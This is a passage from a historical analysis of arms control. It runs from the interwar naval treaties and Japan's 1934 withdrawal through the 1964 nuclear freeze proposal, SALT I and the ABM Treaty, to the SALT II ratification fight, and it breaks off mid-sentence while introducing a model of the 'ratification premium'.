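The Admiralty was probably too confident when it also claimed in 1932 that there could be no real doubt about the size of a ship's guns. Counting ships was easier than finding out how they were armed and armoured. After the treaty lapsed, Japan built its Yamato-class battleships in great secrecy to hide their firepower and armour.

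### Why aircraft and armies stayed unlimited

The same governments discussed limits on air and land forces several times between the wars and agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon switch to making bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up many trained men. A government could not have told from outside whether a rival was complying.

On-site inspection could have worked better. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied officials supervised disarmament inside Germany, and both the British and French governments thought this had worked. France wanted inspections in any general agreement on armies and aircraft, but Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know.

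The British worried about what inspections would reveal to their friends as well as their enemies. At Locarno in 1925 Britain had promised to help France against a German attack, and the French government might stop believing the promise if it saw that British stores were empty. American officials feared that inspections would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

These documents are good evidence for the trade-off between transparency and security, but inspections weren't the only obstacle to an agreement. France wanted to be sure that Germany would stay militarily inferior, and Germany had little reason to accept that permanently. Even perfect inspections could not have settled their disagreement over the ratio between their armies.

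### Cruisers and the London treaty

Borah voted for the naval treaty but warned that it left submarines and almost every other modern naval weapon unlimited. Senator William King of Utah expected the money saved on battleships to go into submarines and aircraft. They were right that competition would shift to other weapons, but cruisers became the main problem. Nuclear competition later shifted in a similar way, from missiles to warheads.

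The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. *Treaty Cruiser* explains that this maximum also became a minimum in practice, because no navy wanted cruisers weaker than those its rivals were allowed to build. According to Asada, Japan's cruisers were faster, longer-ranged and more heavily gunned than the American ones, and its navy intended them as substitutes for the battleships it could not have.

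The treaty encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers, which would later replace battleships. It limited carriers, but most of that allowance was still unused in 1922, while the battleship allowance was nearly full. It also let navies convert some hulls into carriers that they would otherwise have scrapped. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes how the United States turned two battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and how Japan converted Akagi and Kaga.

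A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit the smaller ships and failed. France and Italy stayed away, and the United States, Britain and Japan couldn't agree on how to divide the tonnage. A conference in London in 1930 produced a treaty limiting them. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, according to the Peace Economy Project, and gave Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers. The five powers also agreed not to start any replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows. The US Senate approved this treaty by 58 votes to 9.

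The London treaty of 1930 closed the worst gap in the original bargain, but it also extended a system of ratios that many Japanese officers hated. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent at the Washington conference, another admiral, Katō Kanji, had shouted in tears that for him the war with America had started. After 1930 such officers began to challenge the treaties seriously.

### Why Japan left

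In November 1934 the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, called for a common upper limit for all navies, according to a newspaper cable of the time (Papers Past, *No Ratios*). This fair-sounding limit would have given Japan superiority in its own waters, because the American and British fleets had other oceans to cover.

Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the treaty. Notice from one country ended the agreement for all five, and Japan's came just in time for the treaty to expire on 31 December 1936, the earliest date allowed. In January 1936 Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan, but it did little to stop the return to warship building.

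Japan's politics had changed a good deal since 1922. Takahashi Korekiyo, prime minister at the time, had welcomed the treaty and wanted to spend the savings on infrastructure and education. As finance minister in the 1930s, he again resisted the armed services' demands, and rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

The expected result of an arms race had changed too. Maurer, quoted by Costlow, argues that slow British and American building tempted Japanese naval leaders to think they could rival both fleets. In 1921 the prospect of a huge American programme had made Japan accept 60 per cent. By 1934 the United States had gone more than a decade under the freeze without starting a battleship, and the threat that had helped keep Japan in the treaty was much less vivid.

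The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that American and British leaders were convinced they would win any naval race, so they were not greatly alarmed when Japan walked out. Both sides expected to do well in a race. By September 1941 the Japanese government had concluded that the American navy would pull ahead after the following autumn, and it treated this as a reason to attack soon.

### Did the treaty fail?

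Costlow thinks the treaty mostly confirmed decisions that governments had already made. When Katō Tomosaburō heard of the American invitation, he said that there was no chance of building the eight-eight fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan. Since 1919, British ministers had told the armed services to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. But Costlow also argues that Britain and Japan negotiated because they feared losing a race to American shipyards, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Japan's naval leaders expected a much more intense race if the conference collapsed. Most likely, all three governments wanted to stop building but none could easily stop alone. If so, the treaty made a real difference even though they already wanted what it required.

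His criticism of Western rearmament is harder to answer. Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap, and at times the United States didn't even build up to its treaty limits. The treaty didn't require this restraint, and a thrifty Congress might have done much the same without it. But the expectation of further agreements gave politicians a good excuse to wait, and they kept waiting after Japan had changed its policy.

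Coe and Vaynman's judgment is more favorable and more modest. They conclude that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade but continued to compete in other arms. The evidence supports this. The parties scrapped ships they had already begun to build, so they were giving up ships they had wanted. It is less clear how much money they saved overall, given what they then spent on cruisers and carriers.

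The freeze broke down because Japan's new leaders preferred an arms race, no longer accepted 60 per cent as a fair place to stop, and had pushed aside the politicians who made the bargain. Monitoring had not failed, since Japan gave two years' notice that it was ending the treaty and didn't secretly build a battle fleet first. Germany, which was outside the treaty, added to the strain by starting to rebuild its navy, and in 1935 Britain made a separate naval agreement with it that set aside the limits of Versailles.

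## The freeze refused in 1964 and SALT I in 1972

Japan left the naval treaty when its leaders would no longer accept second place. Unequal strength was an even greater obstacle to controlling nuclear weapons, because for four years only the United States had them. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Within days the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before settling the controls. Baruch was asking Moscow to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the Americans kept their weapons, and his plan was never adopted. The Soviet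 Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### An American offer from far ahead

By January 1964 both superpowers had missiles that could cross an ocean, but the United States had several times as many. President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the two countries explore "a verified freeze of the number and characteristics" of their long-range nuclear weapons and defences against them (reprinted in Russian Life, 2007). In his *Message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, Johnson told the delegates at Geneva that all his proposals could be achieved at once if nations had the will.

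The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions* records that in June his own officials were still working out what they were offering, including how to control launchers, whether to limit research and prototypes, what counted as a missile defence, and whether inspectors making spot checks would also need aerial surveillance. In July a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress because "the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964).

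The Soviet Union refused because a freeze at existing levels would have made a large American lead permanent, and it expected to close the gap if it kept building. In the simple game set out earlier, the leader may reject a freeze with equal limits because it would rather race. A freeze at existing levels instead protects the leader's advantage, so the side that is behind but catching up prefers to race.

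Inspections were the other obstacle. The American proposal called for extensive checks on Soviet territory, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that Moscow mainly feared giving away targets. That fear made sense for the weaker side, because a small missile force is easier to destroy in a surprise attack if the enemy knows where its missiles are. Inspections would therefore have put the Soviet Union at greater risk in 1964 than after it had built a large force.

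But the Americans didn't want the inspections either. Coe and Vaynman quote a closely involved official who thought they were no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow. Inspectors checking a ban on new warhead designs, for example, might have learned how American warheads were meant to get past Soviet defences. Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have refused at home, confident that the Soviet Union would reject them and take the blame. It may have made the 1964 proposal partly for this reason, which makes the proposal a weaker test of what two willing governments could have agreed.

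Some senior Americans would not have accepted equality in any case. Paul Nitze, then Secretary of the Navy, argued in 1966 that American nuclear superiority was stabilising because the Soviet Union was on the political offensive and the United States was not. According to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter of a book about him, he was willing to limit arms as long as the limits kept the United States ahead.

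### What had changed by 1972

The Soviet Union kept building land-based intercontinental missiles after 1964, while the United States stopped adding them in 1967. By May 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,618 launchers for these missiles, counting those under construction, and the United States had 1,054, according to the Department of State (1972). The United States was still ahead in bombers and in the number and quality of its warheads. Neither government could expect to disarm the other with a first strike or to gain a decisive lead by building more of the same weapons.

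Both countries could also watch each other from orbit. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to build, and a satellite camera can see the excavation and the new roads around it. Satellites could also watch the few large shipyards that built missile submarines. They could not reliably count missiles, since a country could keep spares in a warehouse. The negotiators therefore limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes), whereas the 1964 proposal had focused on missiles.

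Coe and Vaynman treat the two negotiations as a test of their theory. The proposals were alike in most respects, and in their view the second succeeded because satellites had replaced inspectors. This is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effects of monitoring and parity, because both had changed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the Soviet Union had objected to the numbers in 1964 as well as to the inspections. American satellites had also been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, well before Johnson's offer, though the coverage and quality of the photographs improved greatly afterwards.

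The timing of the talks suggests that parity mattered at least as much. Johnson pressed for an agreement on strategic arms during his last two years in office, when satellites were already good enough to count silos. The Soviet leaders delayed, linking the subject to Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the Office of the Historian. They agreed to begin only in the summer of 1968, by which time their building programme had closed much of the gap with the United States. The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August postponed the talks, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 under President Nixon.

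The talks soon stalled over which weapons to cover. Moscow wanted a treaty on missile defence alone, where it feared American technology, while Washington insisted on at least some limits on offensive missiles, where the Soviet arsenal was growing fastest. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* dates the end of the deadlock to 20 May 1971, when the two governments announced plans for a treaty on missile defence together with partial limits on offensive weapons.

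### Why they limited missile defence

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The permanent one, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited interceptors, launchers and radars for shooting down incoming missiles.

Missile defences only destroy other weapons, but there is a reason to restrict them: they work much better against a weak retaliation than against a full attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and whoever strikes first destroys 800 of the other's. One side then builds a defence that can stop 150 warheads. If its rival attacks first with everything, 850 still arrive. But if the side with the defence strikes first, its rival has only 200 left to fire back, and 50 get through. In a bad enough crisis, a government with such a defence might think it could survive a war if it started one.

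The rival would see this too, and would probably build more missiles. If the defence could stop 150 warheads, the rival would need 350 to survive a first strike to be sure that 200 got through. If only a fifth survived, it would need a force of 1,750, which is 750 more than it would need without the defence. Cheap defences can in principle slow an arms race, but in the 1960s adding warheads looked cheaper than stopping them.

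The treaty therefore banned any nationwide defence. Each country could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they couldn't combine to protect a whole region. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* explains that these limits left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

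The rules on radars were especially detailed because large radars take years to build, and a country that already had suitable ones all over its territory could have added interceptors fairly quickly. Without such rules, the early stages of a breakout might have looked like ordinary air defence or space tracking. A country could put the missile-defence radars around its capital in at most six areas, each no more than three kilometres across. It could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, where they would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

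Other articles closed off ways around the limits. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and they could not upgrade air-defence missiles to shoot down long-range ones. If someone invented a defence that used neither interceptors nor radars, the two governments would have to discuss limits on it before deploying it.

The immediate effects were modest. The Soviet Union kept the system it had built around Moscow. The United States went on building a site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had to abandon another it had begun in Montana. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Grand Forks site came into full service in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

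### The launcher ceilings

The other agreement, the Interim Agreement, covered offensive missiles and was meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete one. It banned new silos but let each side finish those already under construction. Each side could add submarine launchers, up to a fixed ceiling, only if it scrapped an equal number of older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
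|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Highest number of submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Highest number of modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| All launchers | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The totals stayed the same however many replacements a country made. To reach 950 submarine launchers, the Soviet Union had to give up 210 older launchers.

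So the Soviet Union could have about 38 per cent more launchers than the United States. This was partly because a freeze fixes whatever exists on the day, and the Soviet Union had been building while the United States had not. The ceilings also left out much of what the United States had, including long-range bombers, of which it had about three times as many as the Soviet Union, and aircraft at bases in Europe within reach of Soviet territory. British and French missile submarines weren't covered either. Moscow declared that if America's allies acquired more of these submarines, it would be entitled to more of its own, but Washington rejected the claim (Aerospace Corporation, *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 2021).

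The size of missiles caused more trouble than their number. The largest Soviet missile, which NATO called the SS-9, could carry a far heavier load than any American missile in general use. The agreement barred the Soviet Union from adding launchers for missiles this heavy or converting smaller silos to hold them, and it forbade enlarging any silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent. But the two sides never agreed on what made a missile heavy, and the American delegation announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Americans had also wanted to ban missiles on mobile launchers, because satellites would have trouble counting them. The Soviet Union refused, so the Americans only declared unilaterally that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

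Both SALT agreements relied entirely on each side's own monitoring of the other. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, although neither had to change its existing building practices. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would meet to discuss anything suspicious. This monitoring suited a limit on silos and submarines, which take so long to build that a cheat would probably be caught well before it gained much.

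It is harder to say how much either side gave up. In a secret telegram from the Moscow summit, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a colleague that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned". He said the Soviet Union could otherwise have built about 25 more missile submarines and any number of SS-9s. Kissinger was supplying arguments to use against critics in Washington, so he had good reason to make the bargain look one-sided. His claim about American plans is still believable, because the United States had no new silos under construction and the State Department confirmed that the main American missile programmes could continue. His estimate of what the Soviet Union would have built is much less certain.

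The launcher freeze was therefore shallow for the United States by the standard Downs and colleagues proposed. It may have been much deeper for the Soviet Union, which had been adding launchers every year.

### Two routes through Congress

The two governments began keeping to the limits before ratification. They agreed that, from the day of signing, neither would do anything the agreements prohibited unless one gave notice that it was not going ahead with them. This went further than a signatory's usual duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose, because it also covered the detailed terms.

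The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. Lang (2017), in *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, reports that the two opponents, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, thought it immoral to give up an available means of protecting the population. Senator Edmund Muskie, who supported the treaty, hoped that approval would commit both countries to comparable restraint in weapons the agreements didn't cover (Congressional Record), but it did not.

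Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement as a congressional-executive agreement, which needed only a simple majority in each house. The House approved it by 330 to 7 on 18 August, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. In the Senate it met resistance from Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who favoured missile defence and distrusted the policy of improving relations with Moscow.

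Jackson knew he couldn't defeat the agreement, so he tried to control the next one. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". Voteview records that the amendment passed on 14 September by 56 to 35. Only two senators then voted against the agreement as a whole, according to *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon. The House accepted the Senate's version, Nixon signed it on 30 September, and both agreements entered into force on 3 October.

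"What is wrong with parity?" Jackson asked, and parity was hard to vote against. But his definition of equality changed during the debate. On 3 August he wanted the two sides to have equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. A week later he wanted the launcher count to reflect how much weight the missiles could carry, and by September he was including bombers. Adding payload would have made the Soviet advantage look larger, while adding bombers would have made it look smaller. Krepon thinks the vagueness helped Jackson, because it let him become the judge of whether any later treaty met the test.

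The amendment did not bind the president, but it narrowed the range of deals that could win 67 votes in the Senate. An unequal ceiling would now look like defiance of Congress, even if the United States got something else in return. The amendment remained a constraint on SALT II, which was signed in 1979 but never ratified.

Another critic, William Van Cleave, a strategist who had worked on SALT, compared the agreement's terms with earlier American negotiating positions. In July 1972 testimony, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), he said that both the military balance and the American position in the talks were eroding rapidly. Kissinger compared the same terms with what would have happened without an agreement, and concluded that the Soviet lead would have grown faster. Both comparisons could be correct. Kissinger's is the better test of whether to sign in 1972,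 but Van Cleave's is a reason to ask whether Washington should have bargained harder or built more in the years before.

### More warheads on the same missiles

The launcher ceilings left a very large gap because the Interim Agreement did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. These are warheads that travel together on one missile and separate in space, each heading for a different target. By 1972 the United States was fitting its missiles with them.

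The United States replaced 550 older Minuteman missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads instead of one. That alone added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. The new Poseidon submarine missile usually carried about ten warheads. American long-range warheads, including those on bombers, rose from roughly 6,000 at the time of SALT I to more than 9,000 by the end of the decade. The Soviet total at least doubled from roughly 2,500 over the same period, as Moscow began deploying MIRVs of its own in the mid-1970s.

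MIRVs also removed some of the safety that equal numbers were supposed to provide. In the earlier example of two states with 1,000 missiles each, the state with three warheads on every missile could aim two at each of its rival's silos and have a third of its warheads left. If both sides have MIRVs, each can do this to the other, so whoever strikes first does better even at exact parity.

SALT left MIRVs alone partly because a ban would have been hard to monitor. Kissinger called a ban "unobtainable" in his telegram. A satellite can count silos, but it cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Flight tests are much easier to observe, because a missile has to release its warheads one after another and radars can follow them. A ban on testing might therefore have worked if the two sides had agreed to it before either had perfected the technology.

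By 1970 a test ban no longer looked fair, because the United States had tested MIRVs successfully and the Soviet Union had not. A ban would have locked in the American advantage, much as the 1964 freeze would have done. Each government proposed terms that suited its own position. The United States proposed to ban both testing and deployment, but with on-site inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let its engineers catch up. Satellites couldn't have verified that ban.

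The United States had justified MIRVs largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. This argument became much weaker when the ABM Treaty limited those defences to a small number of interceptors. The programme continued anyway, because it already had momentum and the Pentagon valued MIRVs for other purposes, including attacks on Soviet silos.

Jackson had warned in May 1972 that the agreements would probably bring "an accelerated technological arms race". He was right about that, and also right that the danger to the United States would come from the bigger Soviet missiles, which could each carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered MIRVs. The new SS-19 was considerably larger than the SS-11 it replaced but still complied with the limit on silo size, since Moscow had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had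 thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully.

### Stability or advantage

The usual explanation of SALT I is that both governments recognised a common interest in not wasting money on defences, which could not protect either side from retaliation and would only provoke more missiles. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* and work by the political scientist Brendan Green challenge this explanation. They argue that important American officials saw arms control as a way to compete. By capping the number of launchers, where the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, Washington could shift the competition to accuracy, electronics and quiet submarines, where it expected to win.

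The documents support this view. In a memorandum of May 1969, Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve equality "at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, sought a much larger advantage. In 1971 they had the delegation ask for four American missile-defence sites to one Soviet site. Later they wanted to put short-range interceptors beside every American silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. While Nixon was telling Congress that the agreements would restrain a wasteful arms race, his administration was developing a new submarine missile, bomber and land-based missile.

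However, the ABM Treaty doesn't fit the theory very well. Laird and Packard considered missile defence an area of American strength, because it depended on advanced computing and precision manufacturing. A government trying to steer the race toward its technical advantages would be unlikely to start by giving up one of the most promising. Congress changed the Pentagon's position. Nixon's Safeguard plan for a dozen missile-defence sites survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they wouldn't get the money for the full system, and from then on they wanted a treaty that held the Soviet Union to the same low level.

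Maurer argues that the officials who wanted an advantage were playing for time. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of defence, testing of fixed land-based systems at agreed ranges, and withdrawal at six months' notice, so they could treat it as a pause until American politics changed. The permission to test is good evidence for this, because the Pentagon preferred a higher risk of Soviet cheating to a complete ban, which would have been easier to verify. The withdrawal clause is weaker evidence. The Pentagon and some of Kissinger's staff insisted on it, but the State Department described it at the time as standard in post-war arms treaties.

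Nixon also turned down the most ambitious Pentagon proposals, because he and Kissinger thought Moscow would accept only equality in missile defence. He may have backed the new weapons partly to win support for the agreement at home. According to Cameron, he needed them to keep the support of Laird and of conservative voters. Cameron also recounts that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts and accepted the terms because Congress would not pay for a bigger effort. On this evidence, Nixon was negotiating from a weak position, and the technological competition that followed was more a way of coping with the terms than a plan.

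The stability explanation also fits the record only in part. It accounts well for the ABM Treaty, which Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted for the sake of stability. But it explains the handling of MIRVs poorly, because two governments concerned mainly with removing the temptation to strike first should have put those weapons near the top of the agenda. Both governments were also seeking unilateral advantage, even though *Public Law 92-448* (U.S. Congress, 1972), which approved the Interim Agreement, endorses their joint declaration that doing so is inconsistent with preventing war.

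Much less is known about Soviet motives. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Cameron quotes, thinks Moscow wanted to turn its new strength into diplomatic prestige. An agreement that treated the Soviet Union as America's equal would have brought that prestige, and it would also have limited a technology in which the Soviet Union was behind.

This mixture of purposes probably helped the agreements survive, but officials who saw the ABM Treaty as a pause had no reason to keep it once they thought the United States could gain more by leaving.

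### Keeping to a freeze that had expired

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before its replacement was finished. Ten days earlier, the United States had announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the old limits while the talks continued, if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Moscow made a similar statement two days after the American one. Neither government signed anything or took on a new obligation, so the president did not need another vote in Congress.

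Several things made the lapsed limits easy to keep. Both sides hoped for a better agreement and knew that a burst of silo building would ruin the chances of one. Satellite monitoring didn't depend on the agreement being in force. The limits also required little of the United States, which still had no plans for more silos and whose new Trident submarines were years behind schedule. American restraint is therefore weak evidence that the freeze constrained either side.

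The Soviet record is more informative. Moscow had to dismantle older launchers as new submarines entered service, and it continued to do so, but in 1976 it admitted to the Standing Consultative Commission that it had fallen behind. At American insistence, it agreed to send no more replacement submarines to sea trials until it had caught up, and it kept that promise. The older missiles were of limited value, but the Soviet Union did destroy launchers that it could otherwise have kept. The episode also shows that monitoring worked, because each side could see the problem and the remedy came within months.

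The expiry date also tested the ABM Treaty, the other half of SALT I. In May 1972 the American delegation had formally warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the treaty if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. By then it had closed its only missile-defence site and had nothing ready to deploy, while the Soviet Union could have answered any new defence with thousands of extra warheads.

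### The end of the ABM Treaty

The treaty came under more pressure in the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, aimed at a defence based partly in space, and his officials tried to reinterpret the treaty so they could test the technology for it. Congress used its control of the budget to hold them to the traditional reading. Also in 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to take it down.

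So the treaty survived even though the United States wanted to escape it and the Soviet Union had broken it. The Krasnoyarsk radar also fits the theory's emphasis on slow weapons. It took years to build and was not yet working when the Americans found it. One radar would not have given the Soviet Union a national defence anyway, so the United States could safely complain for six years instead of withdrawing from the treaty.

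In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. A few days later it broke ground on a missile-defence site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The administration said it was concerned about blackmail by smaller hostile states with a few long-range missiles, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. North Korea had fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and a treaty between Washington and Moscow could not limit North Korea's missiles.

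The danger from third countries was real, but it was not new, so it can't be the whole explanation. As Lang recounts, Nixon had presented Safeguard partly as protection against the small nuclear force that China was expected to build within a decade. He still signed the ABM Treaty. In 1972, a national defence against China would also have alarmed the Soviet Union, which was building missiles rapidly.

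By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was struggling to maintain the forces it had inherited. Russia and the United States still had parity in numbers, with thousands of nuclear warheads each, but they no longer had parity in the sense that matters for a freeze. The United States no longer expected a race if it left the treaty, and it expected to win if one did start. In the terms of the simple game, the value of racing had risen above the value of the freeze for the United States, and more monitoring could not have changed that.

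For some years the American bet looked sound. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security, since a few dozen interceptors could not stop a Russian retaliation. Three weeks before the treaty ended, he signed a new agreement with Bush to cut deployed warheads. Russia's main immediate response was to declare that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles. The two countries had ratified different versions of START II, and it had never entered into force.

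Russia's larger response came later, in March 2018, when Putin unveiled a heavy missile, a manoeuvring hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, all designed to get past American defences. He said that Russia had begun work on such weapons because the United States had left the ABM Treaty, though he may have wanted some of them anyway.

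## SALT II, signed in 1979 and never ratified

In his 1972 amendment, Jackson had asked for equal limits in the next agreement. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Negotiating the details took until 18 June 1979, when President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but both governments kept to most of its limits for seven years.

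### The ceilings and the counting rules

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as printed by the American Presidency Project, sets an overall ceiling and, within it, lower ceilings for weapons with several warheads. The 1979 totals below come from data the two governments exchanged at the signing. The approximate figures for multiple-warhead (MIRV) weapons come from Reagan's *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986).

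| What counted | Ceiling | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | about 1,050 | about 750 |
| MIRVed missiles on land and at sea | 1,200 | about 1,050 | about 750 |
| MIRVed missiles on land | 820 | 550 | about 600 |

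The drop to 2,250 would have required the Soviet Union to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. The MIRV ceilings were well above what either side had, so both could keep building for years. The gap between 1,320 and 1,200 left room for 120 bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft carrying a warhead. Each such bomber beyond 120 reduced the number of MIRVed missiles allowed by one.

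Satellites still couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators counted by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher built for that type counted as MIRVed. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead and MIRVed missiles looked alike, and the treaty counted them all as MIRVed. It also limited each existing type of land-based missile to the highest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. The limit was ten for the SS-18, which had replaced the SS-9, and six for the SS-19.

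Each side could introduce one new type of land-based missile. A missile counted as new if its size, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of its warheads and the devices that aim them) differed from an existing type by more than 5 per cent. As in SALT I, each side relied on its own satellites and sensors to check the other's compliance.

### The case against the treaty

Critics objected most to the Soviet heavy missiles. The treaty let Moscow keep 308 launchers for them and barred both sides from building more, so the United States could not have any modern ones. With ten warheads each, the 308 missiles could carry 3,080, enough to aim two at each of the 1,054 American silos and have 972 left over.

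In December 1979 the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a report that called the treaty unequal, unverifiable and "not in the national security interests of the United States". The vote was ten to none, with seven members voting only "present", according to *The Limits of Arm Control* (Asman, 1983), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The committee also thought the limits on the Soviet Union were too loose to matter militarily.

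The danger to the silos was real, but the treaty had not created it. Without the limit of ten warheads per missile, Moscow could have put more on each SS-18, and every extra one per missile would have added 308 to the total. Most American warheads were on submarines and bombers, which these missiles could not reliably destroy. *Arms Policy*, a later opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, supported the treaty and testified in 1979 that it restricted Soviet forces more than American ones.

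Verification became harder to defend early in 1979, when the revolution in Iran forced the United States to give up its listening posts near the Soviet border. The posts had picked up telemetry, the radio signals that a test missile sends back to its engineers, from launches in Soviet Central Asia. Losing them hardly affected the counting of silos, but it made the rules on new missile types harder to check, because a photograph can't show whether a missile's throw-weight has changed by 5 per cent.

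Then in August a dispute inside the American government about a Soviet brigade in Cuba became public. The troops had been there since the missile crisis of 1962 and had nothing to do with the limits in SALT II. But the affair delayed the Senate hearings and looked like an intelligence failure when the administration was asking senators to trust its intelligence.

### Carter's search for votes

Carter had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1 bomber. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes how his reputation as a dove hurt him. After the 1978 elections, his aide Madeleine Albright calculated that to get the treaty through the Senate, he had to keep every vote he had and win 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

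Carter needed a respected hawk to vouch for the treaty. Henry Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, who wanted to run for president, came out against it in June. That left Sam Nunn of Georgia, a conservative Democrat whose judgment on defence many colleagues followed. Nunn was willing to support the treaty if Carter raised defence spending by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 per cent and resisted going higher for months, but on 12 December he announced about 4 per cent. Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him that the United States was still falling behind the Soviet Union.

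The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in late December ended the bargaining. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty.

Reagan later said that SALT II had been clearly headed for defeat. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues quote, thinks the Senate would have approved it if it had voted in the second half of August 1979. Nobody can test either claim, but the treaty was in trouble before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In November, the Foreign Relations Committee had backed it by only 9 votes to 6. That was short of the two-thirds majority needed in the full Senate, and the committee was expected to be more favorable.

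### Why consent costs a dove more

Kreps and colleagues conclude that doves can win the Senate's consent to arms control agreements, but have to make more concessions than hawks to get it. They call these extra concessions a ratification premium. They were examining whether arms control is like the opening to China, which people often say only a president with Nixon's anti-communist record could have achieved.

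Their model starts from how much each politician values military strength. If a country spends a share m of its resources on its forces and its rival spends a share f, a politician's satisfaction is

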